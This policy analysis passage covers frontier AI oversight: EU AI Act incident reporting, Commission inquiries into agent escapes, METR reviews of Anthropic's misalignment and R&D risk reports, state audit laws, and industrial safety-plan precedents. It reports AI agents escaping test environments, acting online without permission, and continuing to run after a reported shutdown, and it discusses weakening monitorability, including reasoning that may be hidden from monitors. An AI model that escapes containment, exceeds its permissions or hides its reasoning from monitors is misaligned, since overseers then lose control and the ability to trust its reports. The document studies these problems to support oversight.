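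The Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that it had no formal report on the RubyGems incident, which happened in May as well. Independent researchers made this incident public too.

### A lower threshold that still missed the warnings

OpenAI may not have broken the law by staying silent about the wiki and RubyGems. Under the Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hennis points out that filling a dormant wiki with agents' chatter doesn't obviously fit any of these. OpenAI has described its agents' activity on RubyGems as harmless tasks and retrieval of public information, and could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

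The European threshold is still better than the Californian one, since the Hugging Face breach led to a report in the EU but none in California. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required that report but might not require one for future incidents. The wiki and RubyGems incidents support that concern. Both began before the breach and, like it, involved agents doing things on the internet that OpenAI had not allowed. They were less harmful, but reports of them would have been more useful to a regulator because there was still time to act.

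The Code partly addresses this. Under the Code, companies should consider "near misses" as well as serious incidents when they look for risks, review their frameworks and update their Model Reports. But a near miss doesn't trigger a separate report, so the AI Office might hear of it only months later in a revised document, and only if the company had noticed it and thought it important. The Code also suggests watching public forums, as one monitoring method, for signs of how people and systems are using a model. Hennis notes that this might have exposed the agents on the wiki, but the Code doesn't require this particular method.

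The Code also provides that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which is meant to make reporting less frightening. This may encourage developers to report borderline cases, but probably less so now that both companies could face formal proceedings over incidents they disclosed themselves.

### Whether the Act covers a test

A more basic dispute is whether the AI Act applied to these incidents at all. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic were running tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach and that some think it covers only models already on sale.

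Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who offered a compromise. The official said that the AI Office will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face serves developers all over Europe, so the requirement of an effect on the EU market would not be hard to meet in that case.

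The official's position seems easier to defend for GPT-5.6 Sol than for OpenAI's research model. OpenAI sells a version of Sol, so it had a duty to assess and reduce that model's risks anyway. A court could find that the Act did not cover the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, even though it was the more dangerous of the two.

The official's rule also applies only after a model escapes, so the AI Office would have little say before then over how Halden contains an unreleased model. Virkkunen has argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the duties to notify the Commission and to test during development support that view for models a company intends to sell. California's quarterly summaries may reveal more than the AI Act about a model that a company keeps in-house indefinitely, even though the rest of SB 53 is weak.

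### Follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In mid-October, Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* cites a Euronews report that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic because the Commission found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The subjects match those the Mondaq article gives for August, so Virkkunen may have been describing the earlier letters. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the Commission contacted both firms again in October and asked whether the breaches had affected organizations based in the EU.

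By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's spokesperson had described the questions in more detail. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. It also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, and asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

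The first question could reveal whether OpenAI has told the Commission about the more than 80 losses of control it reported to California. The question about monitoring is unusual because it concerns a trend across models rather than a particular accident. If a developer can no longer follow how its models reason, a safeguard that looked adequate in last year's Model Report may have stopped working, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

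Both companies have replied, but the Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg, it plans to open formal proceedings against the companies in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. A formal case would force the Commission to defend its reading of the exemption, perhaps in court.

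Politics may affect the timing. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and in July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law. The Commission also has milder options than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. He argues that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single penalty.

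### How much the AI Office can check

The AI Office receives unredacted documents, but companies write them. A company may state in its Model Report that a safeguard blocked 98 percent of attacks, and the AI Office would need the model, suitable computers and skilled testers to check this. It has the legal power to demand access to the model, but it is still assembling the computers and testers.

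In September the Commission was building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely only on providers' statements, according to etailment, citing the German technology site Heise. It has also sought contractors for technical help, including evaluating the safety of AI agents. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, has become its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts also advises it.

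Staffing may be a bigger constraint than expertise. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The group recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office needed knowledgeable staff to read most of the 30-odd replies from August at about the same time as OpenAI and Anthropic were answering questions about their breaches.

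In November, Pour Demain, two other groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare, such as how much computing power they used and what their evaluations found. They also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

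The letter's example of computing power is a good one, because a developer that understates its training computation could avoid the 10²⁵ threshold, and the AI Office might never receive a notification, a framework or a Model Report. Verifiers would therefore first have to find out which models exist.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU also does not require an independent outside investigation after an incident. OpenAI set the limits on what METR and Redwood could examine in July, and a company could do the same after a future breach. The AI Office could fill some of the gaps by demanding documents, but only if it knew which ones to ask for.

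People who work with providers can report to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool, in any EU language, and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. Contractors can use the tool, whereas SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover hired testers. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider through a separate channel. There is no public count of the reports either channel has received.

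The public sees very little of this. Signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports when doing so is necessary to reduce risks. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions. A European watchdog group that wanted to compare a company's promises with its conduct, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex, would probably have to use the documents written for California.

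### Whether the dialogues changed anything

No public evidence shows that a compliance dialogue led a company to add a safeguard, delay a model or cancel a test. The Commission says the dialogues are meant to improve providers' practices, but it has not named an improvement. Some improvements may have gone unreported, because a company has little reason to advertise that a regulator persuaded it to fix something, and the Commission would damage the trust that the dialogues depend on by publicizing such cases.

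The public evidence is not encouraging. OpenAI had been subject to the Act's duties for nine months when its agents first got onto the internet in May 2026, and in July it still ran a hacking test without the monitors it used elsewhere. The dialogues might have prevented other accidents without anyone hearing about it, but they evidently did not fix this problem. The Commission's follow-up questions also suggest that it did not know how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their practices since the summer, despite close contact with both.

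The evidence that pressure from the Commission affected disclosure is slightly better. On September 7, Regnier warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box", and on September 16 OpenAI announced its new internal timetable for disclosing incidents. But researchers had exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents in the same two weeks, and California had just opened its investigation, so the warning may have been a minor reason for OpenAI to become more open.

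The replies to the Commission's latest questions could settle more questions about the Act's effects than anything published so far. If OpenAI wrote that it had tightened a safeguard because the AI Office objected to its Model Report, that would be direct evidence of a kind missing for every other law. The AI Office may publicize measures it takes against a provider in some cases, so formal proceedings might eventually make such a reply public.

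## Outside review of safety claims, from METR to the Illinois audits

Outside groups have begun to do some of the checking that regulators can't yet do themselves. In October 2026, the testing nonprofit METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That section of the August report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

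Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy required it to publish the report, as the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains. No law required Anthropic to publish the report or to have anyone review it.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case on misalignment from eight claims. Two of these are that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the skills needed to do serious harm unnoticed) and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic is less confident about whether monitoring and security would stop the harm anyway, which other claims address. If a model had hidden bad aims in all its work, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

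METR's best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. Suppose Halden's newest model can't yet plan a week-long theft of its own weights. The risk this month is low even if Halden's monitors are poor. But the next model may be able to plan the theft, and Halden will then need good monitors.

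METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is probably the most serious criticism in the review, because a regulator learns very little from a finding of low risk if the method would produce it even when the risk was higher.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a critical review to be published. But the public never sees the reviews that companies veto, so the published ones may give too favorable a picture of the industry.

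### Redactions that hide bad news

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

Anthropic had a decent reason to withhold some details, because an attacker could use a description of what a monitor misses. But this reason applies mostly to unfavorable findings. If Halden's monitor catches 95 of 100 planted attacks, Halden can safely publish that number, but it will want to redact how the other five got through. Redaction for security can therefore make a safeguard look better than it is, even if no one intends to mislead. SB 53 allows redaction on the same grounds, so the frameworks that companies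 publish in California may have the same bias.

The confidential summaries that developers send to California's OES don't necessarily correct it, because a developer could leave out the same examples.

Within a week of METR's review, Anthropic made a related admission in a filing required by securities law for its planned share sale. The company acknowledged on October 26 that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehavior, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, which may be a stronger reason for candor than a $1 million fine.

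### More access, more redaction

METR had also reviewed Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026. It examined the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

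METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a whole field. The review probably improved the document, since METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised version, but there is no sign that the review changed a safeguard.

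For the August report, METR examined the same topic with far more access, including data on unreleased models and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress appeared to have been crossed.

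Normally a company alone judges whether a model has reached one of its thresholds. Here an outside reviewer with access to the company's internal data came close to disagreeing with that judgment. A regulator reading only a summary could not have done so.

The public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote of METR's accompanying study of the company's pace of research, "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. METR disclosed that the redactions removed some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk.

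METR could disclose this because it had negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR had no such right in a summer pilot at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A law could give every reviewer this right with almost no risk to trade secrets, and readers would at least know when something important was missing.

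### Eleven months without a filter

METR's reviews did not address what may be the most serious failure in the August report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

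Anthropic later used one of its models to review everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Even so, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and it downgraded its own safety verdict from February.

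The public knows about this because of the Risk Reports. SB 53 almost certainly didn't require Anthropic to report the gap as an incident, since there is no sign that it hurt anyone. But in February the filters were still off on those platforms, so a reviewer who had only that month's report would have had little chance of learning of the gap. An auditor with access to the company's systems could have compared the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its filters screened, and asked about the missing 133 million.

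### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois will be the first state to require outsiders to check developers' compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, after the state House passed it 110 to 0. The act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

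The audits start on January 1, 2028, a year after the act's duties on whistleblowers and disclosure to the state take effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Apart from its audit requirement, the act closely resembles the laws of California and New York, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A developer is unlikely to run a separate safety program for Illinois, so the audits could improve practice well beyond the state.

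It is less clear how much anyone outside the company will learn from the audits. The version of the bill that one chamber sent to the other gave the state only a redacted copy of the auditor's report. If the signed act kept that arrangement, the state attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, would read a report from which the developer had already removed passages, and the public would probably see no more than that. The redacted copy would presumably still include any finding that the company broke a promise, but it might omit the evidence. METR's experience suggests that the missing passages could change a reader's view of a safeguard.

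Illinois could fix this by receiving the full report in confidence, as the AI Office does with frameworks and Model Reports. The state would then have to protect the report from hackers, which is a real burden, but governments already do this for other industrial secrets.

### Following a framework and having a good one

Illinois requires compliance audits, which check whether a company did what its framework says. METR's reviews are much closer to adequacy audits, which assess whether following the framework keeps the risk acceptably low.

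Suppose Halden rewrites its biology threshold so that the model reaches it only when untrained volunteers using the model match professors. The volunteers score 57 percent, the graduate students 60 and the professors 85. The compliance auditor confirms that Halden ran the test before release, recorded the scores accurately and had the right person sign the result. The model is far below the threshold, so the framework doesn't require a filter, and Halden passes the audit.

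An adequacy auditor would point out that people without laboratory training can now plan almost as well as graduate students, and would fail Halden for not building the filter.

A much safer company can also fail a strict compliance audit. A rival with a strict threshold and an excellent filter would fail if it published its yearly review two weeks late.

The difference already matters for Anthropic, which keeps its legal framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of Encode says the legal framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Illinois auditors check only the legal framework, their audit could exclude the Risk Reports and the weaknesses METR found in them.

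Compliance audits would still be useful because California has few ways to find out whether a developer has broken its own framework, and an auditor with access to the company's records would fill much of that gap. An auditor might also have asked OpenAI to settle the meaning of its disputed clause on misalignment safeguards months before it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

Adequacy is much harder to audit than compliance because there is no agreed standard for what is safe enough. METR's conclusions are expert judgments, and other experts might disagree. It would be unfair to fine a company because its auditor was stricter than a rival's. A legislature could avoid this by requiring opinions on both compliance and adequacy but penalizing companies only for noncompliance. A published opinion that a framework is inadequate would still embarrass the company and give lawmakers some of the evidence that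 SB 53 was supposed to produce.

### Who would do the audits

Under the Illinois law, developers hire their own auditors, and an auditor who writes a harsh report may not get next year's contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out standards for the outsiders the company works with, including that they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's and named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator.

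Accenture's independence is open to question. It already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms embedded in an AI company should not have other significant business with it. This seems right, at least for audits that a state relies on. If Halden pays a firm $2 million for an audit and $50 million to sell its products, the firm has an obvious reason to be lenient.

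Nonprofits such as METR avoid this conflict, but they depend on companies for access, and a developer can decline to invite a critical reviewer back. A law that requires developers to admit an auditor reduces this problem only a little if they can choose the auditor.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has argued that no credible system of independent auditors exists yet, as Tech Jacks Solutions reports. Its members include companies that the rules would bind, which gives it a motive to argue this, but the shortage of auditors looks real. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's new access, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team of that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, so that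 some problems go unreviewed.

Even with six auditors per company, auditing five developers would take 30 people who understand how frontier models are trained and own no shares in the companies they audit. Most people with that knowledge work for the developers, often for pay that no auditor can match. Illinois left about 18 months between the signing and the first audits. That may be enough time to train compliance auditors, but it is probably too little to train many people who can judge whether a company's argument that its models aren't misaligned is sound.

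### New York's office and its 72 hours

New York chose a permanent office instead of audits. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets up an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. A permanent office can build expertise over time, and the department has more experience than an emergency agency such as OES in overseeing companies that are reluctant to explain their conduct.

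New York also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If the reporting period for the Hugging Face breach had started on July 20, a report would have been due by July 23 in New York and by August 4 in California.

However, New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. In OES's view, the breach did not meet that definition, so on that reading New York's shorter reporting deadline would not apply to it.

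Early reports of qualifying incidents will often be wrong. In July, OpenAI found a version of its research model still running days after staff had reported a complete shutdown. The 72-hour rule will therefore be most useful if the office treats the first report as a rough draft and asks follow-up questions, because a company that expects to be penalized for every early mistake will write as little as it can.

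### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

Every arrangement so far assumes that the developer can find out what its models are doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on December 2, 2026, gives reason to doubt this.

Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. The institute calls a system monitorable to the extent that such monitors can catch it misbehaving. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from pre-release tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and no other method can yet fully replace what monitors learn from reading it.

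A developer can only disclose what it can measure. Suppose Halden's monitors raised no serious alerts last quarter, and Halden reports this honestly to OES. The models may have behaved well, or the monitors may have missed something, and Halden doesn't know which. An auditor who checks the report against Halden's logs will find that they match, because both come from the same monitors.

Auditors can do somewhat better by planting examples of misbehavior and counting how many the monitor catches. But this tests the monitor only on the kinds of misbehavior someone thought to plant. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

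The finding also weakens METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the risk was low, which was that the models were not capable enough to do great harm. As that reason weakens, Anthropic will need to rely more on monitoring, which is also getting harder. A future Risk Report that still rates the risk as low will need a better argument than the one METR reviewed.

Some useful rules don't depend on solving this problem. Anthropic admitted in the August Risk Report that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write what the grader likes and leave out what a monitor needs to see. Nobody can yet say precisely how much harm this does, but a company knows whether it has done it. In its framework, a company could promise to avoid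 the practice or to disclose every exception, and an ordinary compliance auditor could check that promise against the training records.

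## Mandatory safety plans in other industries

Governments have required safety plans from meat packers, chemical plants and oil drillers for decades, long enough for researchers to measure some of the results, which nobody can yet do for frontier AI. Pollution fell under these requirements, and food contamination probably did too, but some of the plans were so careless that nobody can have read them closely.

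### When a plan is the right thing to require

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, worked out when a government should require plans instead of equipment or results. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, a regulator can find equipment that works well and require it everywhere. If the regulator can measure the harm cheaply, it can set a limit and let firms choose how to meet it. Plans make sense when neither condition holds, because firms then know much more than the regulator about what could go wrong.

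Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Nobody can measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. The leading developers are more alike than food processors are, but Coglianese and Lazer also count differences over time, and a safeguard that suits this year's models may be useless for next year's. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, by Stavins and Miller, reports a model from their project in which plans are more likely to be the cheapest way to reduce a risk when its size is uncertain, as it is with AI.

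But this is only an argument that the alternatives are worse. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the conditions that rule out other kinds of regulation also make it hard for officials to recognize good management. A regulator that doesn't know which safeguard to prescribe may be unable to tell whether a company has chosen a good one.

What the law has to require depends on how far a firm's interests overlap with the public's:

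| Does planning pay for itself? | Does carrying out the plan pay for itself? | What the law must require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the situation in the last row is probably the most common. Frontier AI seems to belong in that row, since a thorough risk assessment is expensive and acting on it may delay a product.

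They also show how a badly designed duty can discourage firms from looking for problems. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that a safety study will reveal a change that saves it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. Now suppose the law requires the firm to make any change the study reveals, and there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a change that helps only the public and costs the firm $2 million. The study's average value to the firm drops to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not do it.

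If the study itself costs $50,000, the firm will do it only if the expected penalty for skipping it is more than $150,000. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the state would have to catch more than 15 percent of the firms that skip it and fine them the full amount.

SB 53 partly shares this problem, because it punishes developers for breaking their promises but lets them decide how often to look for risks from internal use. Holden Karnofsky felt a similar pressure at Anthropic to find that models fell short of the thresholds.

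### Toxic chemicals in fourteen states

The best evidence that mandatory plans can work comes from American factories. In the 1990s, fourteen states passed laws that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Under the Massachusetts law, for example, a factory that used large quantities had to trace the chemicals through its operations, look for ways to use less, and get a state-authorized planner to certify the plan. The factory didn't have to carry out the plan, and the public couldn't read it.

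Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants covered by these laws with plants in other states. The data followed plants over time, so she could compare changes in pollution as well as levels. Otherwise, a law could look effective just because the state's factories had always been clean. The comparison with other states also helps separate the laws' effects from national trends, which would have affected both groups.

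Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more than comparable plants did, and were more likely to change their operations to produce less pollution in the first place. Bennear found that the laws reduced releases by 30 percent, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), a review of research on regulation. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds.

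The difference disappeared after the laws had been in place for six years. Factories covered by the laws may have found the cheap improvements early and then run out. Factories in other states may also have caught up, in which case the laws still helped by bringing improvements forward several years. If SB 53 followed the same pattern, a study in 2028 could find an effect that was gone by 2032. AI might differ because new models bring new risks and perhaps new cheap ways to reduce them.

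*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found a smaller effect. It used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programs to estimate that releases fell by 11 to 15 percent, across nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years. It treats the programs as voluntary, so it doesn't directly test Bennear's result. But if programs without a mandate achieved between a third and a half as much, some of the benefit may come from getting managers to look at the problem at all.

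Toxic waste is often wasted material, so a factory that produces less of it may save money. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of Massachusetts factories said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, although no law required them to. AI safeguards offer fewer such savings. For example, monitoring uses computing power and brings the developer no obvious saving in return.

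The pollution figures also have a weakness that could affect counts of AI incidents. Factories reported their own releases, and only if they used more than a certain amount of a chemical. A factory that dropped just below that amount disappeared from the data, so it appeared to have stopped polluting. Stavins and Miller report that this may account for up to 40 percent of the apparent fall in releases in Massachusetts. When their project ranked factories in four groups by reported releases, ignoring this behavior could put a factory in the wrong group 45 percent of the time.

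California's count of critical safety incidents could fall for a similar reason, if more accidents stayed just outside the definition.

### Bacteria, fish and explosions

Food safety resembles AI safety in that an inspector can't see the danger. For most of the twentieth century, US federal inspectors checked meat by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued a rule requiring meat and poultry plants to write a hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) plan. A plant has to chart each step of production, find the steps where it can control a hazard, and set a limit for each of those steps, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It also has to decide how often to check the limits and what to do when something goes wrong, and keep records of all this.

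A control point is much like a capability threshold with a safeguard attached. But a cook can read a thermometer every hour, while a developer may take weeks to test whether a model has crossed a threshold and still be unsure.

The department tested meat before and after the rule and found Salmonella 10 to 60 percent less often afterward, depending on the product. Illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who report these figures, caution that the comparisons don't control for anything else that changed in those years. The study of factories is therefore much stronger evidence, even though the fall in Salmonella was sometimes larger than the effect that study found.

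The plans themselves were poor. The department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44 of them and incomplete hazard analyses at 42.

Oddly, meat got safer while the plans were this bad. Perhaps even an incomplete plan makes a plant more careful. But the department also set limits for Salmonella and E. coli and tested samples against them, so a plant could not satisfy the regulator with a document alone. The limits seem at least as likely as the plans to have caused the improvement, and the data can't separate their effects.

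The department had an inspector at every plant, but these inspectors had learned to examine carcasses. They could check whether a plant followed its plan, though most could not judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing all the plans in their areas would take up to five more years. The Food and Drug Administration, which supervised fish processors, did worse. It visited each processor about once a year and usually examined a single product line, which wasn't running during about half of the visits. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply with it.

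The evidence for chemical plants is thinner. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US agencies began requiring companies to analyze how their plants might explode or leak. The rule to protect workers came in 1992, and a similar one to protect the surrounding public followed in 1996. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40 percent fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997. But the first rule came halfway through that period, and a few large accidents can dominate such totals.

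Coglianese and Nash summarize a Harvard conference at which one participant guessed that the paperwork for the 1996 rule took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year. The rule covered more than 15,000 facilities, so that is under seven hours a year for each. That seems a small burden, but it also raises doubts about how much thought went into some of the plans.

The same conference also covered schemes with little or no effect. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary program for metal finishers. About 300 firms joined and reported large improvements since 1992, but many of those improvements predated the program. SB 53 likewise can't be credited with frameworks that companies wrote in 2023, before it became law.

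### Letters in restaurant windows

Some laws require firms to publish information rather than write a safety plan. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* describes two studies of such laws. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) found that when water suppliers had to mail customers a yearly list of the suppliers' drinking-water violations, later violations fell by 30 to 44 percent. Jin and Leslie (2003) studied more than 13,000 restaurants in Los Angeles County, where inspectors began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade. Where restaurants had to display the card, hygiene scores rose by over 5 percent and hospitalizations for digestive disorders fell by 20 percent. Restaurants with an A earned almost 6 percent more than before.

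These results help the case for SB 53, which relies heavily on publication. But diners can read a letter grade in a restaurant window in a second and eat elsewhere if they dislike it. A safety framework takes hours to read, and its readers may be unable to tell whether the tests it describes are any good. An AI catastrophe could also harm people who aren't the developer's customers, and they can't protect themselves by choosing a different chatbot.

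The water suppliers are a closer comparison because most people can't switch to another water company. Embarrassment or fear of stricter rules may have been enough to change the suppliers' behavior. But the letters listed violations of limits the government had set for every supplier. When each AI developer writes its own rules, an honest list of violations may most embarrass the developer with the strictest rules. The grades that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute give developers are more like a restaurant's grade card, but developers don't have to display them.

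### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a pipe carrying very hot air. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

*The Nimrod Review*, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the government, concluded that the dangerous design had been in the aircraft for decades, and that a competent safety case would have exposed it and prevented the crash. The people who prepared the actual case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified".

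Another company, QinetiQ, was supposed to check the work independently, but Haddon-Cave found the company much too compliant. There had also been a warning in 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Nobody used that accident to reconsider the safety of the whole fleet.

This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI developers that have started to write safety cases, as OpenAI did in 2026. Suppose a developer asks a team to argue that its new model is safe to train. The team knows that training begins on Monday and that the last six models caused no trouble, so it will probably find an argument. If the developer instead asks the team to work out how the model could cause a disaster, and to list whatever it can't rule out, the document may have the same headings but would be much more useful. A regulator who only checks that a safety case exists can't tell which task the team was given.

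A safety document that nobody reads can be worse than no document if people rely on it. Nimrod crews, for example, had reason to believe that experts had examined their aircraft.

### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the animals a spill could harm, though none of them live there. The plan, which the federal government approved in 2009, also named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, Representative Ed Markey pointed out that three other large oil companies' plans also mentioned walruses. The same contractor had written the plans, and someone had presumably copied a passage meant for Alaska.

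By then BP needed its plan, because an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 had killed 11 workers and begun to release millions of barrels of oil. The references to walruses are good evidence that neither the companies nor the officials who approved the plans had read them carefully, though this error had nothing to do with the explosion.

Specific rules are not necessarily safer than plans, because companies can treat any kind of rule as paperwork. Before the explosion, the government regulated offshore drilling mainly through many narrow technical requirements. According to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), many observers had thought those rules were working well. Investigators later blamed the rules for a "compliance mind-set", in which companies worked through a checklist and paid too little attention to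 how separate risks might interact.

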